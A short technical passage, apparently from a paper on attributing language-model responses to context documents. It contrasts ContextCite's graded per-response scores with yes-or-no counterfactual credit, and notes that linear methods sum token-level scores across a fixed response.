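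The result does not rule out methods such as ContextCite, which can score a prompt with a few dozen runs. Those methods give graded scores for one fixed response, while counterfactual credit is a yes-or-no decision about whole documents, with a guarantee that covers every text the model might write. Combining the tokens is also much easier for a fixed response, because the total log-probability is a sum over tokens. Any method that satisfies linearity therefore gives the whole response the sum of its scores for the individual tokens.
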